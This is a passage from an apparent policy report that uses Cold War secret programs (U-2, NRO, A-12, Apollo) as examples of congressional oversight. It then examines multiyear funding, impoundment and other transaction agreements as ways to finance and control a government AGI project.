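In 1956 the CIA's director briefed two senators and two representatives on the U-2 spy plane. One of them, John Taber, had sat in on Engel's meeting with Groves in 1945. Fewer than 350 people in the government, Congress and Lockheed knew about the aircraft before the Soviet Union shot one down on May 1, 1960. Most other members of Congress learned of the program then, and Eisenhower stopped the flights over Soviet territory.

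CORONA, the first American satellite to photograph the Soviet Union, began in much the same way in 1958. The CIA secretly bought the cameras, while the Pentagon paid for the rockets and launched them under cover of a scientific program called Discoverer. About a dozen attempts failed before one returned a capsule of film in August 1960. CORONA flew until 1972, when better satellites replaced it.

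These programs are the best evidence for not interfering in secret projects. The U-2 showed that the Soviet Union did not have the lead in bombers that many Americans feared, and reconnaissance also disproved the supposed "missile gap". Congress presumably avoided paying for some weapons as a result.

The few members who could have asked questions mostly chose not to. In the 1960s, the subcommittees responsible for intelligence typically met about five times a year for a few hours, and their staff usually lacked the necessary clearances. One CIA official recalled that the agency "practically had to beg them to hold hearings". Senator Leverett Saltonstall, one of the four briefed on the U-2, said there were subjects he would rather not know about.

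Other members wanted more oversight. In January 1956, a group of 32 senators led by Mike Mansfield proposed an intelligence committee modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Eisenhower opposed it, as did Richard Russell, who chaired the Armed Services Committee and had influence over every intelligence bill in the Senate. The proposal failed that April. Eisenhower had meanwhile appointed a board of private citizens to advise him on intelligence, partly to keep Congress out.

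### Permanent committees

That arrangement broke down after newspapers reported in December 1974 that the CIA had spied on Americans at home. The House and Senate each opened an investigation. The Senate investigation, led by Frank Church, documented plots to assassinate foreign leaders and a long-running program to open Americans' mail.

The Senate created a permanent intelligence committee in May 1976, and the House followed in July 1977. The committees have staff with security clearances and write the annual bill that authorizes intelligence spending, which gives them power over the agencies that the old subcommittees rarely exercised.

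The Senate also tried to prevent the new committee from growing too close to the agencies, as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had, by reserving seats for members of four other committees and limiting service to eight years. The Senate dropped the time limit in 2004, after the 9/11 Commission argued that members needed longer to build expertise.

### Billions that nobody had added up

The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) has bought and operated US spy satellites since 1961. At first only five members of the House Appropriations Committee knew it existed, and the government did not acknowledge it publicly until 1992. In 1994, the Senate intelligence committee realized it did not know how much the NRO's new headquarters in Virginia would cost.

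The headquarters of the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) cost up to $347 million. The NRO had spread the cost over several years under its "base" budget, a general heading for running costs, and had never listed the building as one item, so a senator could have read every budget without seeing a total. At the Senate Intelligence Committee's hearing on August 10, 1994, published as *NRO Headquarters Project* (1995), senators accused the office of hiding the expense. But Senator John Warner conceded that Congress had known about the building and that each year's budget had included money for it. Members of the House Intelligence Committee thought the senators should have studied the matter more carefully.

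The committee suspended $50 million and capped the project at $310 million. Congress also required any intelligence construction project above $750,000 to have its own line in the president's budget.

In 1995, Senate committee staff found that the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) had far more money than it needed for the year, and both chambers complained in June. In September, the Los Angeles Times' *Secret Agency Reportedly Salted Away $1-Billion Fund* (1995) reported that the office had accumulated more than $1 billion without informing the Pentagon, the CIA or Congress. An internal survey had already put the unspent balance at $1.7 billion. Further review raised the estimate to $3.7 billion, and the NRO's new financial manager later put it at about $4 billion.

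Satellites take years to build, so it is sensible to carry some money over from one year to the next. But launches slipped, managers canceled programs, and the emergencies they had saved for did not happen. An office that requests and receives $500 million a year but spends only $400 million because of delays will have $400 million left over after four years, though none of its requests will have looked unusual.

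The NRO had grown out of separate program offices that hid their work even from one another. Each kept its own accounts and did not routinely report its balances to the comptroller at headquarters. Laurie found that the NRO's leaders did not know the total of these balances. The intelligence committees reviewed requests for new money, so they had little reason to notice that unspent money from earlier years was accumulating.

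The practice was legal, and Senator Bob Kerrey, the Senate committee's vice chairman, said that no money had been lost or misspent. But Congress had been approving funds based on a false understanding of what the NRO needed.

Congress took back much of the NRO's unspent money. Aviation Week's *Senate panel sees NRO forward funding larger than expected* reported that lawmakers cut $1.2 billion to account for the balances and that another $820 million went to operations in Bosnia, a decision that led the Senate committee to ask further questions. The U.S. Senate's *Specter (and Others) Amendment No. 2882* (1995) proposed that, from fiscal 1997, the NRO could carry over only enough money to run for one month. It also called for a joint review by the inspectors general of the CIA and the Defense Department. The final intelligence act required the president to report on financial management, and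 Clinton sent that report to both committees (Clinton, 1996, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*).

A new director, Keith Hall, brought contracts and accounts under central control. Laurie, writing for the NRO, says other departments were copying the agency's methods by 1999. Kerrey, who said "We've got to get back to black," co-chaired a commission that in 2000 recommended a new, more secret office for advanced satellites, exempt from many of the usual funding rules.

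The committees had existed for almost two decades before they noticed the money, which is a poor record. Once they did, they could act quickly because they had staff who could demand the accounts and a budget bill they could cut. The episode suggests requiring an AGI project to report its total unspent balance with each annual budget request, which would take little effort. This requirement would matter more under Harris and Harris's plan for no-year money, since large balances would then be normal.

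### An aircraft too secret for the Pentagon's own analysts

The Navy developed the A-12, a planned stealth bomber for aircraft carriers, as a special access program from the beginning, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991). In January 1988 McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics won a fixed-price contract with a ceiling of about $4.8 billion. The companies would bear any cost above that, and the first aircraft was due to fly in June 1990.

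Wayne Abba was then the Pentagon's senior analyst for contract performance. His office routinely checked large contracts for signs of overruns, but Abba (2026) recalls in *The A-12 Cost Overrun* that it could not check the A-12 contract because it was classified. The office got access only on March 26, 1990, during a review of four major aircraft programs that Defense Secretary Dick Cheney had ordered. An analyst reported the same day that the contract was a disaster. Within a day or two, the head of the office, Gary Christle, estimated that it would exceed its ceiling by at least $1 billion.

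Christle used a standard method. The contractors' monthly reports compared the value of finished work with its cost, and he compared those figures with the records of earlier aircraft at the same stage. The Navy had already been sending the reports to Cheney's department every quarter, where they stayed in special access storage.

Security rules hampered another group of cost analysts. When they visited General Dynamics in January 1990, they had to leave their notes with the company for a security review. The company lost one set, then concluded that it had contained nothing classified. The Department of Defense Inspector General questioned why a contractor should control the notes of the people checking its work.

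Secrecy was only part of the problem. A Navy cost analyst with access to the program had seen a possible overrun of $200 million in July 1989. That October the Pentagon comptroller's staff projected a $500 million overrun and a year's delay, but withdrew their draft after the Navy secretary and John Betti, the under secretary for acquisition, disagreed. One admiral suppressed unfavorable cost figures to protect approval of the program's next step. A Navy inquiry concluded that officials could have identified the trouble if they had used the existing controls properly.

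Betti heard Christle's estimate on April 4 but did not raise it with Cheney as a serious warning, because he regarded Christle as a "new kid on the block" on the A-12. Christle was new because the access rules had kept him out of the program, which also delayed his warning.

On April 26, Cheney gave Congress a favorable report on the A-12. On May 31, the Navy ordered six more aircraft for almost $1.2 billion. The next day, the contractors told the Navy that they would miss the schedule and exceed the ceiling by more than they could absorb.

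Members of Congress then asked the inspector general to investigate, and Betti resigned in December after the findings came out. Cheney refused to "ask Congress for more money and bail the contractors out", and the Navy terminated the contract on January 7, 1991, before any A-12 had flown. GAO calculated that Congress had appropriated about $6.7 billion for the program, of which the Pentagon had spent about $3 billion.

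The contractors sued, and the case lasted 23 years. The Navy wanted back about $1.35 billion that it had paid for work it never accepted. The companies replied that the government had learned how to build stealth aircraft in earlier secret programs and had wrongly kept that knowledge from them. To test that defense, a court would have had to examine those programs. After witnesses revealed military secrets in two depositions in 1993, the Air Force warned that more questioning would be dangerous, and the judge stopped the questioning.

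In 2011 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in the A-12 case that neither side could win on an issue that no court could safely examine. It left the money where it was and sent the case back to the lower courts, according to the opinion on FindLaw. The justices suggested that parties to future secret contracts could account for this risk when negotiating the timing and size of payments. The contractors settled in 2014 for $400 million in aircraft and services, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government and Contractors Seek to End Long-Running "A-12" Litigation*, and Congress had to authorize the settlement.

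A government that hires AI companies for secret work could run into the same problem. If a training run failed and the company blamed classified information that officials had withheld, Congress might never learn from a court who was at fault.

### Apollo

In May 1961, President Kennedy publicly asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon. NASA, the civilian space agency, then needed both an authorization and an appropriation every year. Spending on Apollo peaked in fiscal 1966 at $3 billion, or 2.2 percent of federal spending, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. The Manhattan Project peaked at 1 percent. Apollo cost $19.4 billion in total.

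NASA's research money generally did not expire at the end of the year, but Apollo still depended on Congress because it needed billions of new dollars each year.

On January 27, 1967, a fire during a ground test killed three Apollo astronauts. NASA appointed a board to investigate, and the Senate space committee at first questioned only senior NASA officials. Apollo Explorer's *Moonport*, a history of the launch site, recounts that both chambers held wider inquiries after the board reported. According to NASA's *Apollo 204 Review Board Summary*, the board's central finding was that the test conditions were "extremely hazardous" but neither NASA nor its contractor had recognized the danger.

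The hearings also revealed that in late 1965 NASA's Apollo program director, General Samuel Phillips, had sent the main contractor, North American Aviation, a memorandum with a detailed list of complaints. Time reported during the hearings that NASA had considered taking away part of the company's work and that the agency was refusing to release the memorandum. The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center says the Phillips report had little direct bearing on the fire but proved that NASA had not kept Congress fully informed, which the law required it to do.

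Congress could follow Apollo's budget and watch its launches on television, but it did not know that the program's director had lost patience with the company building the spacecraft. This weakens Chessen and Martell's case for Apollo as a model of openness. After the Apollo 1 fire, Congress created a permanent panel of outside safety experts to advise NASA.

Apollo ended gradually. NASA's budget fell after 1966 as the Vietnam War and domestic programs competed for money. The first landing, in July 1969, achieved the program's main goal. In 1970 NASA canceled the last three planned missions, although much of the hardware for them already existed. The final crew left the Moon in December 1972.

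### The programs side by side

| Program | Who authorized it? | Where was the money? | What did Congress learn? | What ended it? | Who inspected it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Roosevelt | Broad Army accounts | Seven leaders learned of the bomb in 1944; most members in August 1945 | A 1946 law moved the work to a civilian commission | Executive branch officials and contract auditors |
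| U-2, to 1960 | Eisenhower | CIA reserve; Air Force engines | Four senior members had briefings | A Soviet missile ended flights over the Soviet Union | No regular outside inspector |
| CORONA | Eisenhower | CIA and Pentagon accounts | A few senior members knew | Better satellites replaced it in 1972 | No regular outside inspector |
| NRO, to 1996 | Defense secretary in 1961; later, annual intelligence acts as well | Secret lines in the defense budget, with large carryovers | A few members at first, then two committees, but not the total balances | Still operating | Committee staff, then two inspectors general |
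| A-12 | Deputy defense secretary | Navy appropriations under special access | Favorable testimony five weeks before the contractors admitted the overrun | The Navy terminated the contract in 1991 | Pentagon cost analysts from March 1990; inspector general and GAO later |
| Apollo | Congress, at Kennedy's request | Public yearly appropriations, mostly without an expiry date | Budgets and hearings, but not the Phillips report | Budget cuts after it reached its goal | NASA's own reviewers, GAO and committees |

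None of these programs had an expiry date or a termination vote, so the blueprints follow precedent in omitting both. In other respects, some of the blueprints go well beyond past practice. Hastings-Woodhouse's board could block the next technical step, a power no one outside these programs' chain of command had. None of the programs had to report whenever its technology reached a set level of capability. Forethought would give legislators from all major parties information that went to four people in the U-2's day.

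Most of the blueprints provide for weaker congressional control of funding than Apollo had, and weaker reporting to Congress than today's rules require of the NRO. Apollo's managers had to justify a public budget every year, whereas only the Commission clearly asks Congress to create an AGI program by law. Of the blueprints, only Forethought's paper on coups specifies which part of Congress should receive regular information. The existing intelligence committees would have a claim to that information if the project counted as intelligence work, but a project at the Energy Department might not qualify.

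These six cases cannot show how much oversight contributes to a program's success. Three of them are closely related, since the NRO took over the reconnaissance programs that the CIA and the armed services had started. Failures also lead to inquiries that leave records, so the A-12 is much easier to study than a secret aircraft delivered on time. Programs that are still secret are missing from the sample. The U-2 came in under budget with almost no scrutiny, and ordinary defense contracts regularly overrun despite full scrutiny.

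In both the NRO and A-12 cases, officials already had the figures that would have revealed the problem. Nobody at the NRO had added them up, and in the A-12 case, the people at the Pentagon who knew how to interpret the figures were not allowed to see them.

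## How can money be committed for several years, and what control does that cost?

Congress paid for Apollo one year at a time, so it could wind the program down by appropriating less. Several of the AGI proposals would commit money for longer. "Multiyear funding" can mean any of four arrangements, some of which would be much harder than others for a later Congress to undo.

### Four ways to commit money

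Multiyear appropriations and no-year funds provide all the money at once. With an advance appropriation, Congress passes the law now, but the agency cannot use the money until a later fiscal year. For example, the spending law for fiscal 2019 gave the Corporation for Public Broadcasting $445 million for fiscal 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Advance Appropriations, Forward Funding, and Advance Funding*.

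A multiyear contract does not itself provide money. The Congressional Research Service's *Multiyear Procurement (MYP) and Block Buy Contracting in Defense Acquisition* (2025) warns that people often confuse ways of contracting for a program with ways of funding it.

Suppose Congress wants to spend $100 billion on computing over five years.

| Arrangement | How the money arrives | What happens if a later Congress does nothing |
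|---|---|---|
| Yearly appropriations and contracts | $20 billion in each of five acts | The project runs out of money |
| Multiyear appropriation | All in the first act, with five years to commit it | The project continues |
| Advance appropriations | One act releases $20 billion at the start of each year | The project continues |
| No-year funds | All in the first act, with no deadline | The project continues until the money is gone |
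| Multiyear contract with yearly appropriations | $20 billion in each of five acts | The government must cancel the contract and pay any fee |

Congress must pass another law, called a rescission, to take back money it has already provided. In July 2025, at President Trump's request, it canceled $1.1 billion that it had appropriated in advance for public broadcasting. A president who wanted to keep an AGI project could veto a rescission of its funding.

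The Congressional Research Service's *Appropriations Duration of Availability* (2024) explains that a $100 billion multiyear or no-year appropriation generally counts in full against the first year's budget. Advance appropriations count in the years when the money becomes available, so the same project, split evenly over five years, would appear to cost $20 billion a year. This makes advance appropriations tempting, and Congress has usually limited how much it may appropriate this way.

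### What the law on multiyear contracts requires

The U.S. Code's *Multiyear contracts*, section 3501 of Title 10, lets the Pentagon buy up to five years' worth of goods in one contract. The head of the agency must first find that:

- the contract will save money, or give defense suppliers stability that yearly contracts cannot
- the need for the goods will stay substantially the same throughout
- the agency can be expected to request enough money each year to avoid cancellation
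- the design is stable and the technical risks are not excessive
- the estimates of cost and savings are realistic
- the contract will promote national security

Any contract above $500 million also needs specific approval in both an appropriations act and another act, usually the annual defense authorization. At least 30 days before signing, the secretary of defense must certify that the price is fixed and that suppliers have delivered enough units to show the actual cost per unit. In "exceptional circumstances", the secretary can proceed without meeting every condition but must explain why.

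Most such contracts have a cancellation ceiling, which is the most the government would owe the supplier if it ended the contract early. The payment covers investments the supplier has already made for work in later years, so the ceiling normally falls as the contract runs. If the ceiling exceeds $100 million, the agency must notify the defense committees and wait 30 days before awarding the contract. The Pentagon may leave the ceiling unfunded, but it must then tell the committees how much is unfunded and assess the financial risk. The Pentagon must also give the committees 10 days' notice before terminating a contract.

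Renting computing power would probably count as a service, and the Pentagon's authority for multiyear service contracts is narrower. Title 10 of the U.S. Code lists five types of service, including aircraft maintenance, pilot training and refuse collection. Computing is not on the list, although lawyers might argue that running a data center on a base counts as operating a military facility.

Civilian agencies such as the Energy Department have more freedom. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 41—Public Contracts*, they may sign five-year contracts for any property or services if the need is "reasonably firm and continuing" and the contract serves the government's interests. If the cancellation ceiling exceeds $10 million, they must notify Congress and wait 30 days. To buy $5 billion of chips over five years, the Pentagon would therefore need approval in two laws, while the Energy Department, if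 it had the money, would need only to give notice.

The civilian rule is stricter in one respect, because it requires the agency to set aside money at the start for the estimated cost of termination as well as for the first year's work.

### What "broad" authority would have to change

The Commission's request for "broad multiyear contracting authority" would conflict with several of these rules. An AGI project could hardly certify a stable design and an unchanging need, because AI chip designers release a new generation roughly every year and the project would expect its need for computing to grow. Nobody has delivered an AGI, so the project would have no earlier cost to use as a guide. The fixed-price rule would also suit the project poorly, just as a fixed-price contract suited the Navy's development of the A-12 poorly.

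A broad law would probably add computing to the list of services, relax the tests for design and need, and perhaps allow contracts longer than five years. It might also give standing approval for large contracts, so the Pentagon would not have to ask for each one. Standing approval would reduce Congress's control the most, because members can now examine each large commitment before the Pentagon makes it.

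Congress could meet most of the project's needs without giving up that control. In 1997 it let the Navy use a single contract for the first four Virginia-class submarines, before the Navy had begun building any of them or could show that the design was stable. The Congressional Research Service calls this "block buy contracting". Such contracts can last more than five years and are less likely to involve a cancellation penalty, but no permanent statute governs them and Congress has to approve each use. Congress has also allowed ten-year contracts for a few rocket propellants.

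Congress loosened the rules for multiyear buying in the 2026 National Defense Authorization Act, passed in December 2025. The act dropped the requirement that savings be "significant". Section 804 requires the Pentagon to request multiyear authority for any major system that it plans to keep in full production for at least five years. Defense analyst Matt Vallone says in *Key Elements of the 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (Vallone, Wills and colleagues, 2026) that this makes multiyear buying the default and risks friction with the appropriations committees.

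Those committees still decide how much to allow. The Pentagon sought up to $28.8 billion in multiyear munitions contracts for fiscal 2026, but the final spending bill approved only part of that request, covering eight munitions, according to Defense Daily's *Appropriators Fund More Multi-Years For Munitions*. In May 2026, House Armed Services Committee leaders proposed contracts of up to seven years for some missiles, according to Bloomberg Government's *Armed Services Panel Seeks to Ramp Up Tomahawks, Key Missiles* (2026).

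### An invented example

Suppose, using invented figures, that the government signs a five-year computing contract for $20 billion a year. The fee for canceling is $24 billion after the first year, $18 billion after the second, $12 billion after the third and $6 billion after the fourth.

| Stop after year | Payments avoided | Cancellation fee | Total saved | Next year's bill, compared with continuing |
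|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $80 billion | $24 billion | $56 billion | $4 billion higher |
| 2 | $60 billion | $18 billion | $42 billion | $2 billion lower |
| 3 | $40 billion | $12 billion | $28 billion | $8 billion lower |
| 4 | $20 billion | $6 billion | $14 billion | $14 billion lower |

Stopping always saves money over the life of the contract. But Congress budgets year by year, and if nobody has set money aside for the fee, most of the savings arrive too late to help the committee that votes to stop. If the committee ended a $20 billion program after the second year, it would free only $2 billion in the next budget. If it stopped after the first year, it would have to find an extra $4 billion and would get nothing for it.

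With yearly contracts at the same price, stopping after two years would save the full $60 billion. But yearly contracts usually cost more. The Congressional Research Service reports that estimated savings from multiyear contracts are often 5 to 10 percent. Actual savings are hard to verify because nobody can observe what the yearly contracts would have cost.

If yearly contracts cost $22 billion each, the government would pay $110 billion over five years, compared with $100 billion under the five-year contract. If it stopped after two years, it would have paid $44 billion under yearly contracts and $58 billion, including the fee, under the five-year contract. The five-year contract saves $10 billion if the project finishes but costs $14 billion more if it stops after year two. If those were the only possible outcomes, the five-year contract would be cheaper on average as long as the chance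 of stopping was below about 42 percent.

That calculation leaves out the effect on bargaining. Suppose a committee wants to see safety test results and the project's managers refuse. Under yearly contracts, the committee can threaten to withhold the next $20 billion, and the supplier would lose all of it. Under the five-year contract, the supplier would still collect $24 billion if the committee carried out the threat after the first year. The managers know the committee would have to explain why it was paying more for no computing, so they can reasonably doubt the threat.

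If Congress provides less than the amount requested for a multiyear contract, the Pentagon has to renegotiate, suspend or terminate it. When budgets shrink, the cuts may therefore fall on programs without such contracts, regardless of those programs' merits.

Congress would regain some leverage if the project had to set aside money for the cancellation fee at the start, as civilian agencies must. The project would need $44 billion in its first year instead of $20 billion, but a committee that later voted to stop the project would not have to find new money for the fee.

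The government could also bargain for a lower fee. The owner of an ordinary data center can rent it to someone else, but a heavily guarded one on a military base might have no other customer. The Pentagon's rules for service contracts encourage agencies to consider reserving the right to take ownership of equipment once they have paid any of its cost that the supplier has not recovered. In the example, the government might then get usable computers for its $18 billion.

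Even without a cancellation, six months of idle computing would cost $10 billion in the example. This matters for Hastings-Woodhouse's plan because she expects the project to need pauses. The contract could let the project use the computers for safety research while a training run is paused, so that not all of that money is wasted.

### The case for long commitments

A chip factory takes years to build, and buyers of large gas turbines and transformers often wait years for delivery. A company that expects only one year of government orders has little reason to hire workers or enlarge a factory to fill them. With a longer contract, it can do both and buy parts in bulk.

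This argument is stronger for things only the government would buy, such as data centers that can withstand attacks by a foreign intelligence service, than for ordinary AI data centers, which private companies are already building on a huge scale for commercial customers.

The government faced a similar problem after the attacks of 2001, when it wanted treatments for anthrax, smallpox and other weapons but companies saw no commercial market for them. Congress responded by appropriating $5.593 billion for Project BioShield, to cover fiscal 2004 through 2013. The health department could promise to buy a treatment up to ten years before delivery, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act*. It could pay up to half the contract's value as the company reached development milestones, but the rest depended on delivery.

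Congress also barred the department from committing more than $3.4 billion in the first five years and required the president's approval to use any of the money, according to *Project BioShield Funding*. The law required annual reports to Congress on the use of the program's special powers, and a later GAO review.

BioShield's first contract, worth $879 million, was for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. The department terminated it in 2006 after the company, VaxGen, missed a milestone. Congress also repeatedly changed the program's funding, and by 2013 it had taken back or moved $2.291 billion, about 40 percent of the program's $5.6 billion. Most of that went to developing treatments that were not yet ready to buy, so the program adapted as Congress learned what companies needed. But a company that counted on the full amount in 2004 would have been wrong.

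The CHIPS Act of 2022 committed much more, with $39 billion for American chip factories and $11 billion for research. Congress had authorized the factory subsidies in January 2021 without funding them. The act released $24 billion of the total for fiscal 2022 and the rest in yearly installments through fiscal 2026. The president had to tell Congress each year how he planned to divide the money among programs, and Congress could substitute its own division in the annual spending bills.

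The Commerce Department pays companies after they prove they have reached a milestone, such as finishing a building or installing equipment. By April 2026 it had paid $13.1 billion, about 42 percent of the direct funding it had awarded, according to GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026). If a company misses the final deadline for its project, the department may demand its money back. An AGI project could pay its suppliers this way, which would give the government more leverage than a cancellation fee.

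But officials can later weaken such terms. In August 2025 the department removed the remaining milestones from Intel's award in exchange for an ownership stake in the company. It now treats Intel's projects as complete once Intel has spent $7.865 billion on eligible costs, whether or not the factories are finished.

Congress can follow these changes partly because the law authorizing the subsidies requires GAO to publish a series of reports. The second, in August 2026, found that the department had canceled $7.8 billion in research awards, out of the $11 billion Congress had appropriated for research. The department had no detailed plan for meeting the law's requirements, which include a national semiconductor technology center.

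### Where the Genesis Mission found $5 billion

BioShield and CHIPS had their own appropriations, but the Genesis Mission had no defined budget at its launch. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports that by July 22, 2026, agencies had committed more than $5 billion and the mission had chosen 278 projects from over 5,000 applications.

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the House science committee that day that the money would come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). This suggests that most of it was existing research money that officials had directed toward AI, not a new appropriation. Overall federal research funding was due to fall in 2027, so other research would presumably get less. The pledge also covers future grant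 competitions, some of which may depend on money that Congress has not yet appropriated.

The same method could not sustain an AGI project for long. The whole $5 billion would pay for three months of the computing in the invented example. Each agency must also spend its share on the purposes in its own appropriation, so officials could not simply pool the money for one very large training run.

At the same hearing, members asked Kratsios about nearly $1 billion in delayed National Science Foundation grants and about large gaps between planned and actual spending. He said he was not aware of the details.

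### When the president will not spend the money

Congress can also lose control of a program through impoundment, when the president refuses to spend appropriated money. The main law on impoundment is the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, which Congress passed after President Nixon withheld billions of dollars from programs he disliked.

Under the Act, a president who wants to cancel funding must send Congress a proposal and may withhold the money for up to 45 days while Congress is in session, then must release it unless Congress has agreed to the cancellation. A president may also delay spending within a fiscal year to prepare for contingencies, to save money through greater efficiency, or where a law specifically allows it, but not because of disagreement with the program. GAO reports violations to Congress, and its head can sue to have the money released.

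The 45 days create a loophole for money about to expire. In late August 2025 President Trump proposed canceling $4.9 billion in foreign aid, much of which would lapse on September 30 if nobody committed it. GAO considers this tactic, known as a pocket rescission, illegal. On September 26 the Supreme Court nevertheless let the administration keep withholding about $4 billion. The Court found it likely that the Act barred the aid groups' lawsuit, but said its order was not a final ruling on the merits. The decision came too late in the fiscal year for the groups to win the money through a longer case.

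The order left Congress in a weak position, because a right to have money spent does little good if nobody can enforce it in time. Companies with signed contracts are better protected because they can sue for what the government owes them if it breaks the contract. A multiyear contract therefore protects a project from a hostile president as well as from a hostile Congress.

A president can let one-year money lapse by stalling until the end of September, but no-year money stays available for the next president or a court to release. Congress could therefore give an AGI project's overseers no-year funds while requiring the project itself to seek new funding every year.

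The Act could also cause difficulties for a cautious president. If the project's leaders stopped a training run because of alarming test results and left the money unspent, members of Congress who wanted to continue could call that an impoundment. The law creating the project could prevent this dispute by specifically allowing delays for safety reasons.

A greater danger is that a president might spend the training money but withhold the oversight money. Congress could reduce that risk by granting legal authority to spend each installment for training only after the administration has released the funds for the project's auditors and safety researchers.

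## What do other transaction agreements change?

Congress wrote its multiyear contracting rules for standard procurement contracts. Officials can avoid many contracting rules by signing an other transaction agreement, a binding federal agreement that is not a standard procurement contract, grant or cooperative agreement. The Pentagon used these agreements for its 2025 deals with four leading AI companies, so an AGI project's managers would probably consider them early.

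### Where the power came from

The term "other transaction" comes from the 1958 law that created NASA, which let the agency enter into contracts, leases, cooperative agreements and "other transactions". In 1989 Congress temporarily gave DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, a similar power for research projects. Congress later made the power permanent and extended it to the whole Defense Department and to prototypes and production, according to GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025). The department committed $1.8 billion through prototype and production agreements in fiscal 2016 and more than $18 billion in fiscal 2024.

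Research agreements pay for basic, applied or advanced research, preferably with commercial as well as military uses. Prototype agreements pay a company to build or adapt something so that the department can test it. Production agreements buy a successful prototype on a larger scale. Prototype agreements accounted for about 90 percent of the $62.9 billion the department committed to prototypes and production from fiscal 2021 to 2024.

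"Prototype" has a broad meaning in the governing statute, the U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*. It includes proofs of concept, business processes and new military uses of commercial technology. Connecting a company's existing chatbot to a classified network would qualify, and training a new model for the government presumably would too.

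The Energy Department has had its own other transaction authority since the Energy Policy Act of 2005. It covers research, development and demonstration projects, and companies are supposed to pay about half the cost where practicable. Congress did not design it to lead into large-scale production. It expires on September 30, 2030, so an AGI project that relied on it after that date would need Congress to renew it.

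### One agreement, step by step

Suppose the Pentagon wants a company to train a model for intelligence analysts and expects the prototype to cost $400 million. One of its offices publishes a short description of the problem and invites companies to respond, perhaps with a brief paper and a presentation. The law requires competition "to the maximum extent practicable". The office then picks a company, and the two draft the terms together, starting from what GAO calls a "blank sheet of paper".

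The agreement must meet one of four conditions:

- a nontraditional defense contractor or nonprofit research institution plays a significant part
- all the significant participants are small businesses or nontraditional contractors
- sources outside the federal government pay at least a third of the cost
- a senior procurement official finds that exceptional circumstances justify the agreement

A contractor of any size is nontraditional, roughly, if it has done no defense work under the full cost accounting standards in the past year. GAO's list of the largest recipients includes Microsoft and AstraZeneca as nontraditional contractors, so most AI companies would probably qualify.

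Because the prototype will cost between $100 million and $500 million, the head of the contracting office must determine in writing that the agreement is essential to the project's success. Congress does not have to be told in advance. If the cost exceeded $500 million, a more senior official would have to determine that the agreement is essential to critical national security objectives, and the defense committees would have to receive 30 days' notice.

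The company trains the model and receives payments as it reaches agreed milestones. If the department decides the prototype has succeeded, it can give the same company a production agreement without a new competition, as long as it chose the company competitively the first time. For an AI model, production could mean running it for the whole department. Officials might also argue that production includes training a larger successor, since the law allows them to "otherwise implement the results" of a prototype.

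For a $10 billion production agreement, a senior official must again make a written finding and notify the defense committees, but only at the time of the award. The committees could therefore learn about the agreement on the day officials sign it, having had no notice of the prototype. Until December 2022, Congress required 30 days' notice for production agreements above $500 million.

The Pentagon can also move into production without a new competition by using a "commercial solutions opening", in which it invites companies to propose commercial products that might solve a general problem. Congress used to limit the follow-on awards to "innovative" products and services but now allows them for any commercial product or service, according to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The department must still justify each follow-on award. Nextgov's *NDAA* (2026)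 reports that these awards can also take the form of other transaction agreements.

### What drops away and what stays

| Rule | Standard defense contract | Prototype agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Acquisition Regulation | Applies | Does not apply |
| Cost accounting standards | Apply to many large, noncommercial contracts | Apply only if the parties agree |
| Certified cost and pricing data | Usually required for large, noncommercial purchases without competition | Required only if the parties agree |
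| Early termination | The government can end the contract; the company generally cannot | Some agreements let either side withdraw |
| Bid protests | GAO and a federal court hear them | GAO generally considers only whether the agency could use this kind of agreement |
| GAO access to company records | Most large negotiated contracts allow it | Allowed above $5 million, with exceptions |
| Appropriations limits | Apply | Apply |
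| Procurement ethics rules | Apply | Apply |

The appropriations limits still apply, so the project in the example would need enough money in a suitable account before it could commit any of the $10 billion.

GAO's access to records has exceptions that could matter for an AGI project. Under the U.S. Code, the access requirement does not cover a company that, in the previous year, signed no other agreement giving the government audit access. This exempts many of the newcomers Congress hoped to attract. If a company's only recent government deals were cooperative agreements or other transactions, GAO can see only the kinds of records that those deals opened to the government. The head of the contracting office can also waive GAO's access after explaining why to Congress and GAO. GAO's right to examine the records ends three years after the final payment.

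Bid protests are another source of information, because a losing company has a reason to look for mistakes. In 2018 the Pentagon awarded REAN Cloud, a small company, a production agreement for cloud services worth up to $950 million, then cut the limit to $65 million. Oracle protested. GAO found that the Army, which handled the award, lacked authority to make it because the prototype agreement did not provide for production and the company had not finished the prototype. In 2022 Congress made such awards easier by allowing them even if the original request for proposals had not mentioned production.

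Congress has also been reducing the data that standard contracts provide. GovCIO Media's *NDAA Ushers in Procurement Reforms to Break Pentagon Stovepipes* reports that the fiscal 2026 defense act raised the threshold for certified pricing data from $2.5 million to $10 million, and the threshold for the cost accounting standards to $35 million. An AGI contract would far exceed both thresholds, but standard contracts for commercial services are exempt from both requirements whatever their size. If officials treated rented computing power as a commercial service, they would lose little cost data by buying it through an other transaction agreement. They would lose much more if they used one to buy something with no commercial market, such as a data center built to resist foreign spies.

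The fiscal 2026 act only corrected a spelling in the prototype statute itself, according to the notes to PolicyRisk's *Authority of the Department of Defense to Carry Out Certain Prototype Projects*. The fiscal 2027 act may change more, but Congress does not appear to have enacted it yet. The House passed its version 216–212 on July 22, 2026, according to CRS's *FY2027 NDAA*, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of its fiscal 2027 defense spending bill cites the act by its Senate bill number.

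The House committee's starting draft, *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027 Chairman’s Mark*, would let officials base an agreement's financial structure mainly on a company's performance, its speed and how well its product meets the department's needs. Another provision would let agencies pay in advance for certain technology subscriptions and reservations, including cloud services, although the government normally pays only for what it has received. An AGI project could use this exception to reserve scarce computing power, but it would bear more of the risk that the supplier fails to deliver.

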